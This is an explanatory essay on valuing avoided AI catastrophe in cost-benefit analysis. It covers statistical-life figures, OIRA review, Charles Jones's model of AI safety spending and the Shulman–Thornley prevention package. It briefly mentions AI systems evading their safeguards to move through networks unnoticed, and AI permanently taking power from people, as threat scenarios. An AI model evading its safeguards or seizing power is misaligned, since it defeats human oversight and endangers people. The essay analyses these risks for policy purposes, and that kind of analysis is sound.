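# Putting a dollar value on avoided catastrophe in cost-benefit cases for frontier AI rules

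## What does it mean to put a dollar value on an avoided AI catastrophe?

Cost-benefit analysis is a way to judge a policy by comparing its expected gains and losses in money. US agencies have used it for decades on car safety, drinking water and air pollution. Some economists, philosophers and think tanks now apply it to the most capable AI systems. They estimate how likely AI is to cause a disaster, what share of that risk a safety measure would remove and how much damage the disaster would do in dollars. They then multiply the three estimates and compare the result with the cost of the measure.

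A frontier AI rule is a legal duty on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It might require a company to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, disclose its safety practices, report serious incidents or obtain a licence. Supporters of such rules worry about large harms that mostly have no precedent. The economics newsletter Platypus Economics mentions a villain who designs a dangerous pathogen with AI's help, attackers who shut down a power grid or cripple a hospital, and AI systems that get around their safeguards and move through real networks unnoticed. Most of these would be catastrophes, meaning very large losses of life or output. A few people fear human extinction. The dollar values of catastrophe and extinction differ by a factor of hundreds or more, so analysts have to state which one a calculation covers.

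A cost-benefit analysis also has to specify what is being valued. Most published calculations about AI estimate the value of safety spending in general, such as research into controlling AI systems, and how much of it a society should want. A rule has different costs, including paperwork, delay and any benefits of AI it holds back, and it lowers the risk only so far as it changes what developers do. Even if more safety spending is worthwhile, a particular bill may not be.

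### The price of a small risk

The dollar value of avoided deaths usually comes from the value of a statistical life (VSL). The US Environmental Protection Agency's web page *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains the term with an example. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to cut their own chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. That would mean one fewer death in the group on average. Together they would pay $10 million, which is the VSL.

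The value of a statistical life (VSL) in the example is a rate of exchange between money and small risks of death, not the price of a person. The EPA's rules typically cut a person's yearly risk of death by 1 in 1,000 at most. The agency warns against reading the VSL as the amount anyone would pay to save a named individual from certain death, and it even proposed dropping the term because it makes people think of a mugger demanding "your money or your life".

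Economists estimate the rate at which people trade money for risk of death mainly by studying wages. If two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 more a year, workers who choose it accept $1,000 for the extra risk, which scales up to $10 million per expected death. Real jobs differ in many other ways, so researchers have to separate the pay for danger from the pay for skill, region and other factors. Purchases of smoke detectors and car safety options give similar evidence, and some researchers ask people in surveys what they would pay to reduce their risk.

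Estimates of the value of a statistical life vary widely. In its guidelines for economic analysis, the EPA (2024) lists 26 estimates, 21 from labour markets and five from surveys, ranging from $1.34 million to $30.23 million in 2022 dollars. The agency fits a statistical curve to them and takes the average, $10.7 million, with a standard deviation of $7.2 million. All 26 date from 1974 to 1991, and the agency concedes that they may reflect "obsolete preferences for risk and income". (The $7.4 million on its web page is the same default in 2006 dollars.) The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets a higher value of $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, effective from 20 March 2026. Part of the difference is inflation, but the department's figure for 2022 was already $12.5 million. The department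 adjusts its value for growth in real incomes as well as prices, whereas the EPA adjusts for inflation alone.

Both numbers are less precise than they look. *Value of Statistical Life*, an article that pools seven meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of many others), estimates $8.0 million, with a 90% confidence interval from $2.4 million to $14.0 million. That is a roughly sixfold range for the best-studied input in the calculation, and the other inputs for AI are much less certain.

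### From airbags to AI

Three numbers go into the benefit side:

**Expected benefit = baseline probability × effectiveness × loss**

The baseline probability is the chance of the harm over a stated period if nobody adopts the rule. Effectiveness is the fraction of that chance the rule removes. The loss is the dollar value of the harm if it happens. The analyst multiplies the three to get the rule's expected benefit, then subtracts its cost. Without a credible probability, the analyst can use break-even analysis to calculate how much risk the rule would have to remove to cover its cost.

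Airbags are an easy case for the formula. According to round figures in the newsletter Platypus Economics, American car buyers spend about $6 billion a year on them and about 5,000 people a year survive crashes as a result, which comes to $1.2 million per life. At a VSL of $10 million, those lives are worth $50 billion. Roughly 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so without airbags the total would be about 45,000 of some 340 million residents, a baseline risk of about 1 in 7,600 per person. Airbags remove about 11% of that risk. The newsletter gives no derivation for the 5,000, but if the true figure were half that, the benefit would still be about four times the cost.

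Suppose there is a 1% chance over the next ten years that AI helps someone release an engineered virus that kills a million Americans, and that a testing rule would cut that chance by a tenth. These numbers are only illustrative. The table compares them with the airbag figures, using the transport department's VSL for both.

| Input | Airbags | AI-assisted pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline probability | About 1 in 7,600 per person per year; from crash records | 1% in ten years; an assumption |
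| Effectiveness | About 11%; an estimate that crash data can check | 10%; an assumption |
| Deaths if the harm occurs | One per fatal outcome | 1 million; an assumption |
| Value per death | $14.2 million; from behaviour toward small risks | $14.2 million; the same figure, carried over to a new setting |
| Expected benefit | $71 billion a year | $14.2 billion over ten years |

Only one of the inputs to the $14.2 billion figure is based on measurement, though the arithmetic is as sound as it is for the $71 billion. If the chance of the pandemic is 0.1%, the benefit falls to $1.4 billion; if it is 10%, the benefit rises to $142 billion. Crash records would reveal a tenfold error about airbags within a year, but no comparable record exists for AI-assisted pandemics.

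Even a measured VSL may not apply well to AI risks. The EPA guidelines list eight features of a risk that affect how people perceive it, including whether it is voluntary, controllable, and ordinary or catastrophic, and warn that applying a VSL to a risk that differs in these features may introduce bias. For example, a worker who takes a risky job for extra pay has chosen the danger, unlike the victim of an engineered virus. According to the agency, studies of voluntariness, control and responsibility have reached no consensus on the direction or size of these effects, so they don't establish that the VSL for AI risks should be higher.

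The method has another problem when the catastrophe is extinction. Multiplying $14.2 million by 340 million Americans gives a loss of about $4.8 quadrillion. With the same 1% and 10%, the expected benefit is $4.8 trillion, or $14,200 per resident, which an average household could conceivably pay over ten years. But if the rule cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, the formula would imply that each person would pay $1.4 million. Most people do not have that much, and they cannot pay more than they own and earn, so a value per life derived from 1-in-100,000 risks overstates the value of very large reductions. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist now on leave at the AI developer Anthropic, has built the best-known estimate for AI around this problem of converting the value of one life into a share of national income.

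The opposite objection is that the sum is too small. Law professor Michael Livermore points out in *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022) that adding up the statistical lives of everyone alive misses what is distinctive about extinction, which would also prevent all future lives. How much those lives should count is an ethical dispute that wage studies can't settle.

### Counting lost output instead

Some analysts value a disaster by the gross domestic product (GDP) it would destroy. US GDP, the market value of everything the country produces in a year, is roughly $30 trillion, or about $88,000 per resident. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is some 160 times that, which explains most of the gap between the two methods. Lost GDP measures what a dead person would have produced, while the VSL measures what people would give up to stay alive, so it also reflects the value of time with their children,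 leisure and everything else that isn't bought and sold.

In the pandemic example, a million deaths at $88,000 each reduce one year's output by $88 billion. Over thirty years, without discounting, the loss reaches $2.6 trillion, compared with $14.2 trillion using the VSL. The actual output loss would also include sales lost because businesses closed or customers stayed away out of fear, but it would exclude most of the value of retired victims' remaining years.

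For a cyberattack, by contrast, lost output can exceed the value of the lives lost. An attack on power grids that cost the country 1% of a year's output and killed 2,000 people would mean $300 billion in lost GDP and $28 billion for the deaths, at $14.2 million each. An analyst who priced only the deaths would miss about nine-tenths of the damage. But adding the two totals can double-count some of the loss, because part of what people pay for when they pay to stay alive is the income they expect to earn and spend.

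The GDP method's estimate of the loss from extinction depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which analysts mark down future gains and losses. Extinction would end all future output, and the present value of that output is this year's output divided by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. If output is $30 trillion and grows by 2% a year, a 3% discount rate gives a loss of $3 quadrillion ($30 trillion ÷ 0.01), and a 7% rate gives $600 trillion. The VSL total, $4.8 quadrillion, is higher than both, even though it leaves out people not yet born, whose work is included in the GDP estimates.

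### Who has to do the arithmetic

In the United States, federal agencies must produce such analyses for major regulations, but Congress and state legislatures can pass frontier AI laws without one. Presidents have imposed this duty by executive order since the early 1980s. The current order, Executive Order 12866, requires a formal analysis of any regulation that an agency expects to affect the economy by $100 million or more. Environmental statutes seldom require one. According to the EPA, the Safe Drinking Water Act is the only federal environmental statute that explicitly does, and some others forbid it. The published calculations about AI therefore come from outside the official process, and an official one would follow only if Congress told an agency to write AI regulations or an agency found the authority in existing law.

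The agency would then send its draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OIRA's staff check the analysis, circulate the draft to other agencies and negotiate changes. In January 2026, for example, OIRA completed 52 reviews, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*. Of these, 45 ended in approval with changes and four in withdrawal by the agency, and OIRA sent none back.

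Graham and Noe (2026), two former OIRA officials, describe in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* how President Trump extended OIRA's review in 2025 to the independent agencies, which had long been outside it. They also argue that the courts increasingly require what OIRA asks for. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court found that the EPA had acted arbitrarily by refusing to consider whether the costs of a decision outweighed its benefits. They expect *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, to push agencies further toward weighing costs and benefits. Graham and Noe admit that their time at OIRA may bias them in its favour. But if they are right, an agency defending an AI rule in court would need to justify its baseline probability without a record of past AI catastrophes to cite.

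OMB's instructions for these analyses are in Circular A-4. OMB (2003) issued the earlier version after public comment and outside peer review, and the Biden administration replaced it in November 2023. On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered the director of OMB to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the one of September 2003 (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). That order makes the 2003 circular the governing text in 2026. The Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that opposes much of the administration's deregulation, also treats the 2023 revisions as gone. Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, welcomed their end in E&E News' *Trump's 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp*.

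For AI, the choice between the 2003 and 2023 versions of Circular A-4 matters most for the discount rate. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*, the 2023 version lowered the rate to 2% and explained when agencies could count effects on the rest of the world. The 2003 version uses standard rates of 3% and 7% and concentrates on effects within the United States. A disaster that would cost $1 billion in twenty years is worth $673 million today at 2%, $554 million at 3% and $258 million at 7%. Under the 2003 version, the main calculation for a worldwide pandemic would chiefly count American victims. That version also mentions academic estimates of the value of a life between $1 million and $10 million but recommends none of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical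 Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, so two departments of the same government can use different figures.

In January 2026, the EPA stopped putting dollar values on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, two of the most heavily studied pollutants. The agency wrote in its analysis that its past practice had often given the public "false precision and confidence", as quoted in the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). Lee Zeldin, the EPA's administrator, replied to critics that it would still consider lives saved when it set pollution limits, ABC News (2026) reported. The research institute Resources for the Future objects in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that an analysis that counts costs in dollars but leaves out benefits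 is lopsided and will lead to worse policy. That objection seems right, since a benefit without a number tends to count as zero. Still, an agency that finds the evidence on air pollution too uncertain to price would hardly accept a price on an AI catastrophe.

### The choice that nobody reviews

Livermore's main argument concerns procedure. OIRA can improve, delay or stop a rule that an agency proposes, but it has nothing to review when an agency proposes nothing. Livermore thinks this does limited harm in fields such as air quality, where established agencies with broad mandates look for problems. Catastrophic risks, among which he counts advanced AI, more often grow because the government fails to act, and no one has to submit a cost-benefit analysis of that failure. Courts do not fill this gap, because they examine the rule in front of them, and a plaintiff generally cannot win by showing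 that the agency should have spent its time on something more valuable. An outsider may petition an agency for a rule and sue if it refuses. *Massachusetts v. EPA*, in which the Supreme Court held that the agency had power over greenhouse gases, began with such a petition. But this route requires someone to file a petition and a statute that already covers the problem.

Agencies have small budgets, many statutory tasks and political leaders who change every few years, and they neglect some risks while overregulating others. A check on excess would be enough if bureaucracies expanded wherever the law let them, but Livermore calls that picture a caricature.

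His remedy is a Catastrophic Risk Review, led by OIRA with a group drawn from other agencies and at least one round of public comment. It would search across the government for measures against catastrophic risks that have benefits greater than their costs, which could include research subsidies and proposals for new laws as well as regulations. He cites two precedents. Under George W. Bush, OIRA sent agencies "prompt letters" urging them to take up worthwhile measures they were neglecting, a practice begun by John Graham, now Noe's co-author. Under Barack Obama, OIRA had agencies review their existing rules for ones to revise.

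Livermore believes that many available steps against catastrophic risks would pass a cost-benefit test even by current methods. He makes this claim about almost all categories of such risk together, and whether it holds for AI depends on the probability and effectiveness figures that anyone using the formula has to assume. His review would at least require an official body to write those figures down and invite the public to dispute them. It would also need money, since he describes OIRA as chronically underfunded, and an administration that wanted to find new things to regulate. The only dollar figures in OIRA's *Introduction to the 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026) are deregulation savings of $211.8 billion in fiscal year 2025 and a projected $1.5 trillion in 2026.

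## How does Charles Jones get from the price of one life to a share of GDP?

Charles Jones, who studies economic growth, concludes in Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, that in most of the cases he considers the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP a year on making AI less likely to kill everyone. That is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school. Jones admits that the question first struck him as "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics". His calculation puts a dollar value on human extinction, and the main version counts only people who are alive today.

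Jones's headline numbers have stayed the same from his January 2025 draft through the March working paper and a later chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) volume. His wording became more cautious. In January he called spending at least 1.8% of GDP "likely optimal", but by March he wrote that it "could be optimal". The chapter's abstract also places the risk in "the next decade or two" instead of the next decade.

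The paper starts with a short argument that needs only multiplication, then builds a model to turn it into a recommended share of GDP. The short argument is sounder than the model, whose large percentages seem to depend on a mix-up of units.

### A hundred thousand dollars a head

Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone. At a VSL of $10 million, avoiding that risk is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to each American. GDP per person is about $85,000, so each American would be willing to pay more than a year's output per person.

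Nobody could pay that much in one year and still afford food, but a VSL values all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 or more, while GDP is a yearly flow. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people can spread the payment over that time, and Jones arrives at roughly 5–10% of income a year. This is the most people would pay to remove the whole risk, and removing a tenth of it is worth a tenth as much.

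Jones came to the question through Covid-19, which killed 1.3 million Americans, a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The country lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on economic activity. Many experts put the risk from AI higher than 0.3%, so he suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. He also cites his 2020 paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, which used an early mortality estimate of 0.44% and found that Americans would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

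The pandemic comparison is weak evidence for any particular figure. Jones notes that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think the 4% loss of output was the right amount. The 1.3 million deaths also happened despite that loss, so they don't show how many deaths it prevented. Without that number, we can't calculate a price per life to apply to AI.

Two economists who commented on the paper add further doubts. Judith Chevalier's comment, Chevalier (2025), *Existential AI risk*, points out that people who stayed home during Covid mainly protected themselves, and that a government that pays for vaccines can give them to its own citizens first. A country that pays to make AI safer also protects everyone else, and may be less willing to do it. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York discussed the paper at the NBER's 2025 Summer Institute. In his slides, Lashkari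 (2023), *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (the title page has the wrong year), he notes that Covid's deaths were clearly identifiable and the costs of fighting it were well defined, whereas AI risk is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. He suggests climate change as another parallel. The United States spends about 0.6–1.2% of GDP on mitigating and preventing it, even though its trends are more predictable and its disasters more concrete.

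### One period, one risk

In Jones's model, one person represents the whole population and divides an income between consumption and safety spending. At the end of a period of several years, humanity either dies out or survives. Spending more on safety lowers the chance of extinction, and survivors go on to enjoy the rest of their lives. The income is fixed in advance, so in this model safety spending never slows AI down or reduces the growth it brings.

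The person should keep adding to safety spending until the last dollar of consumption given up is worth exactly as much as the reduction in risk it buys. Jones rearranges that condition into a product of three terms, where *s* is the share of income that goes to safety:

**s ÷ (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life**

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. The risk is the chance of extinction that remains at that level of spending. The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years divided by one year's consumption. Americans consumed about $56,000 per person in 2023, so a life valued at $10 million is worth around 180 years of consumption.

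For a lower bound, Jones uses an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, and the share of income is almost the same. The 180 comes from regulators' practice. The 1% is deliberately low, as he cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. He says only that the elasticity "seems plausible", and Lashkari put two question marks over it in his slides.

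To get beyond a lower bound, Jones needs to specify how the risk responds to money. He assumes this curve:

**δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)**

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, *x* is safety spending, and φ is the share of the risk that money can remove. The rest, (1 − φ)δ₀, stays however much people spend. Jones chooses α, which sets how quickly the removable part shrinks, based on ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a full year's GDP on safety.

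| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove (φ) | 0.5 | 0–1 |
| Fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP eliminates (ξ) | 0.5 | 0–0.99 |
| Value of life, in years of consumption | 180 ($10 million) | 90–270 ($5–15 million) |
| Years until the risk arrives (T) | 10 | 5–20 |

With these baseline values, spending one year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones also discounts the future by 1% a year and gives future generations no weight. He lowers the value of life because people would be ten years older when the danger comes. Together, this adjustment and the discounting reduce the value of life from 180 years of consumption to about 120.

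The best share of GDP to spend is then 15.8% a year, or close to $5 trillion at today's output. Spending that much cuts the extinction risk by about a third, from 1% to 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5% instead, the best share falls to 8.3%. Halving the value of a life to $5 million also gives 8.3%, and raising it to $15 million gives 20.2%. If the danger is 20 years away, the best share is 10.2% a year, because people have longer to build up protection. Across all the cases in which Jones changes one input at a time, the best share never drops below 5.9%.

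The jump from 1.8% to 15.8% comes almost entirely from the elasticity. At the baseline optimum it is 0.275, more than 27 times the figure in the lower bound, while the remaining risk and the value of life are both smaller. That elasticity comes from the curve Jones assumes. He cites no data on what safety spending has achieved so far, and instead varies the curve's parameters widely.

### When is the best spending nothing?

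Some of the input values in Jones's ranges make safety spending a waste. He finds the boundary by looking at the first dollar. If it buys less than a dollar's worth of expected life, every later dollar buys even less, because the curve has diminishing returns, and the best amount is zero. With a few approximations, the condition for spending nothing is:

**ξ × T × WTP < 1**

Willingness to pay (WTP) is how much people would give up to eliminate the removable part of the risk, measured in years of income. In the baseline it is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6, or 60% of one year's income. Multiplying by ξ = 0.5 and T = 10 gives 3, well above 1, so spending looks worthwhile. If either the removable share of the risk or the effectiveness of spending were one-fifth as large, the result would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero.

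Jones then varies all the inputs at once in a Monte Carlo simulation. For each of 10 million draws, he picks every input at random from its range in the table, with all values equally likely, and works out the best share of GDP to spend. The average is 8.1%. The best spending is zero in 33.1% of the draws and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. If he allows extinction risks of up to 10%, the average rises to 20.7% and the share of draws with zero spending falls to 12.8%.

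The average combines 10 million separate answers, each correct for someone who knows the exact risk and the exact productivity of safety work. A government that knows neither has to choose one budget for all the possibilities, and the best single budget generally differs from the average of the best budgets. Jones also chose the input ranges himself, and the simulation can't establish which inputs are right, only how the answer changes with them.

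A more basic problem is that, in ordinary dollars, the baseline's optimal spending costs more than the risk reduction is worth. In Jones's slides of August 2025, as in the table above, spending a full year's GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person. A year's GDP is about $86,000 a person, so the spending returns 29 cents on the dollar. The optimum, 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, adds up to about $136,000 a person and lowers the risk by a third of a point, which is worth $33,000. That spending also exceeds the $100,000 that the short argument gives for removing the entire 1% risk.

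The discrepancy seems to come from the length of the period, T. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but safety spending in ten-year blocks, so in the formula, setting aside 1% of income funds ten years of safety work but counts as only one year's sacrifice. If the cost also runs for ten years, T drops out of the condition, and spending is worthwhile only if ξ × WTP exceeds 1. That product is 0.3 in the baseline, or 0.4 without the approximations, so the best level of spending is zero.

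This looks like a slip, since the short argument at the start of the paper does spread the $100,000 over the years. Neither Chevalier nor Lashkari mentions it in the comments. Correcting it turns the 1.8% lower bound into about 0.18% a year for ten years, and would move most of the simulation draws that favour spending to zero. With a ten-year period, the risk must be ten times as high for the corrected model to give the same optimum. An optimum of 8.3% requires an extinction risk of 5%, and 15.8% requires 10%.

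Those are the two medians in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. The survey's figures can still produce his percentages, but his cautious 1% can't, at least without valuing people who are not yet born. Jones makes a modest attempt at this by adding one future generation as large as the present population. That triples the stakes, because each newborn has about twice as many years ahead as the average living American. His optimum rises from 15.8% to 29.5%, and in the corrected model it rises from zero to about 2.7%.

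In the same slides, Jones calls it "straightforward to justify" spending a smaller sum, $100 billion a year, or a third of 1% of GDP. Over ten years that comes to about $2,900 per American, which is worth spending at $10 million a life if it cuts the risk by at least 0.03 percentage points. On Jones's baseline curve, it would cut the risk by only about 0.01 points. But on that curve, the first billion dollars is hardly more useful than the hundredth. If early safety research is several times more productive than the curve implies, as it might be in a neglected field, $100 billion a year is worth the money.

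### Can a price from tiny risks measure extinction?

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from people's choices about risks far smaller than 1%. Because people can't pay more than they have, multiplying the VSL by a very large reduction in risk overstates what they would give up for it.

Jones's model makes the usual economic assumption that an extra dollar matters less to people the more they consume. Safety spending reduces consumption, so each further dollar is harder to give up. In the model, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to the inverse square of consumption. At the baseline optimum, people spend 15.8% of their income on safety and live on the other 84.2%. A dollar then matters about 1.4 times as much to them as before, so the dollar price they put on their own lives drops by about 29%. If spending reached half their income, a dollar would matter four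 times as much. Because a dollar matters more and more as consumption falls, optimal spending can never exceed people's income. This effect lowers the baseline optimum from about 21% of GDP to 15.8%.

That deals with the limit on what people can pay, but the calculation also relies on the unsettled assumption that human extinction is as bad as the deaths of everyone alive added together. Chevalier notes that this assumption has precedent but may not match what societies are willing to pay, and Lashkari raises the same question in his slides. Livermore's argument about future lives implies that the total is too low, while Chevalier cites a philosopher who doubts that extinction is bad at all.

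Chevalier tests the assumption on asteroids, which can also destroy a city or end civilisation, and from which no country can protect only itself. NASA started serious work on deflecting them in 2015 and showed in 2022 that it could change an asteroid's path. She puts the chance that an asteroid devastates the United States at 2.4 in a million per year and guesses that the programme has halved it. On those figures, the programme saves about 4,100 expected lives over ten years. At a generously estimated cost of $3 billion, that is around $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark.

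So Americans may not value avoiding extinction as highly as Jones assumes. But a low cost per life doesn't show the most that people would pay. Airbags cost about $1.2 million per life saved, on the figures in Platypus Economics, yet regulators value a life at more than $10 million. Chevalier's low valuation assumes that NASA could have bought more protection at the same price and chose not to, and she concedes that worse returns on further spending would raise her figure. A 2023 survey she cites also points away from a low valuation, since only 9% of Americans thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence.

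Her other explanation, that voters find it hard to judge whether a government is spending enough to guard against an unlikely catastrophe, seems more likely to me than indifference to extinction. She expects this to be even harder with AI, where the probability itself is a matter of opinion. She still says Jones's core conclusion, that society should be investing significantly more, seems "incontrovertible".

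Lashkari also questions whether a probability is the right way to express the danger. Economists distinguish risk, where the odds are known, from ambiguity, where they are not, and many people dislike ambiguity. One standard way to model that dislike is to assume people plan for the worst odds they find credible. This would raise safety spending if the worst case is a high risk that spending can reduce, and lower it if spending can't reduce the risk. Jones's model also assumes people decide once, before the danger arrives, but in reality they will learn more about AI's risks as they adopt it.

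### Money for safety and rules for developers

The model estimates the value of spending, not of a frontier AI rule. A rule could slow AI down and reduce future income, but the model leaves out that loss because it treats income as fixed.

Lashkari doubts that spending on AI safety can be separated from slowing AI down. He consulted a paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, and most of its proposals for reducing catastrophic AI risk would affect the development of AI itself. The economist Joshua Gans, who attended an NBER conference where Jones's paper was at the centre of the debate, goes further in *i think we will be ok*. He argues that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI's improvement dramatically, which he doesn't expect to happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right, the cost of safety is mostly forgone growth, a trade-off that Jones examined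 in a separate 2024 paper.

Jones leaves the choice of policy open. His paper ends by asking whether governments should tax the specialised chips that AI runs on and spend the revenue on safety research. In Gilson's article, he says AI companies are caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each races because stopping alone would change little, and he mentions international agreements like those on nuclear weapons. Jones's model could be used to value the research funded by a chip tax, given an estimate of how productive that research is. Valuing a duty to test AI models before release would require a separate estimate of how much the testing lowers the risk.

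Chevalier raises a further problem with both kinds of policy. Other countries can benefit for free from safety research the United States pays for, and they may speed up to capture the business if it restrains its own AI developers, which could cancel part of the reduction in risk. Jones's model leaves out these effects because it has a single representative person with no rivals.

In September 2026 Justin Wolfers, the economist behind Platypus Economics, retold Jones's argument for general readers and said the right amount to spend on AI safety is "a lot more than we are now". Wolfers disclosed that Jones, a friend, wrote both source papers before going on leave from Stanford to Anthropic. Anthropic sells frontier AI and researches how to make it safe, so it has a stake in how much governments spend on safety and what they require of developers.

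## Do other researchers' calculations point the same way?

Most other published calculations support Jones's conclusion that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, but they do little to justify any particular AI rule. In the most detailed one, about 3% of the budget goes to AI. The only one about regulating AI favors banning the most dangerous uses and leaving most others alone.

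The method is older than the current concern about AI. In his book *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. Mises Daily called that sum an unintentional "reductio ad absurdum" of Posner's school of economics. Jason Matheny argued in 2007 that the ordinary value of a statistical life would justify spending $16–32 billion a year on asteroid defence, according to RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020).

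### A package made up mostly of pandemic measures

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending on prevention, even if it counts only citizens who are alive today. They put a dollar value on a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Shulman has advised the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Thornley is a philosopher who worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

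They take their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next hundred years at 10%, an engineered pandemic catastrophe at 3% and a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85% per decade. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion of at most 9 billion people would kill at least five in nine Americans, so each American has about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next ten years. The chance of an AI catastrophe alone is also about 1% per decade, the same as Jones's baseline.

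Ord's figures don't quite fit this use. His 10% is the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. That includes AI systems permanently taking power from people without killing them, which would not cause 5 billion deaths. His pandemic figure has the opposite problem, because it excludes a plague that kills 5 billion people if the survivors can rebuild.

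The package consists of measures that the US government could fund for a decade:

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Biodefence plans in the Biden administration's 2023 budget, extended from five years to ten | $176.4 billion |
| A Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
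| Steps to reduce nuclear risk, such as taking missiles off hair-trigger alert | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | Up to $10 billion |
| **Total** | **$319.6 billion** |

Shulman and Thornley round the total cost up to $400 billion. AI accounts for more than half of the risk they start from but about 3% of the cost. The AI money would pay for research on getting powerful systems to do what people intend, understanding what happens inside neural networks, and norms and policies for AI. Such research might lead to a frontier AI rule, but the calculation doesn't include a rule's cost or effect.

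They assume that the whole package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85% to 1.75%. To defend this, they ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours that differ wherever we are uncertain, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. They call this a low bar and concede that a full defence would need more room. They give no separate figure for AI, so readers can't work out from the paper how much the $10 billion would reduce the risk.

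The rest is arithmetic:

1. A cut of 0.1 points in the global risk lowers each American's chance of dying by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. The Department of Transportation's central figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, and $7 million was the bottom of its range.
4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, on the harsh assumption that the government pays everything at the start and the risk falls only at the end.

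The benefit is about 1.6 times the $400 billion cost. Roughly 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share of the benefit, $517 billion, is still more than the cost.

Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that figure, the $11.8 million VSL and a 3% discount rate, the benefit rises to $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. Most of the increase comes from their judgement about the package's effect, which multiplies the benefit by five, while the VSL and the discount rate together multiply it by about two and a half.

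The VSL suits this calculation better than it suits Jones's, because economists derive the VSL from similarly small risks and payments. The package is assumed to cut each American's risk by about 1 in 18,000 per year, and it costs around $120 per person per year. Barrett (2017) still avoids the VSL in his method for comparing catastrophe research, because it may be inappropriate for disasters on this scale.

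A test based on medical spending gives a much narrower margin. American researchers often judge treatments by whether they cost less than $50,000 per year of healthy life. Shulman and Thornley think an updated figure would be closer to $100,000, which would make the package worth $412 billion, barely more than it costs. At $50,000, it would be worth about half that and fail the test, although they believe many of the individual measures would still pass.

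Their best evidence concerns pandemics. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad strikes about once a century, the yearly chance is 1%, and lowering it by a fifth is worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures would cost about $30 billion a year, so they could pay for themselves without any assumption about unprecedented disasters. The one-fifth cut is a guess, but the 1% has some historical basis, and nothing comparable supports the AI part.

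### Does every part of the package pay?

A government can fund only part of the package. Suppose that $100 billion of the spending achieves three-quarters of the reduction in risk. On the cautious assumptions, those measures are worth $485 billion. The other $300 billion buys only $162 billion of benefit, so a government that followed cost-benefit analysis would not spend it, even though the package as a whole passes. A critic of an earlier draft made this objection and expected the United States to fund a notably smaller package.

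Shulman and Thornley agreed that the point was important and that a more detailed analysis would need to address it. They replied that the first calculation combines many unfavourable assumptions, including the rounded-up cost, the lowest VSL and the highest discount rate. It also leaves out the benefit of preventing disasters that kill fewer than 5 billion people. They thought it plausible that every measure would pass with more reasonable inputs.

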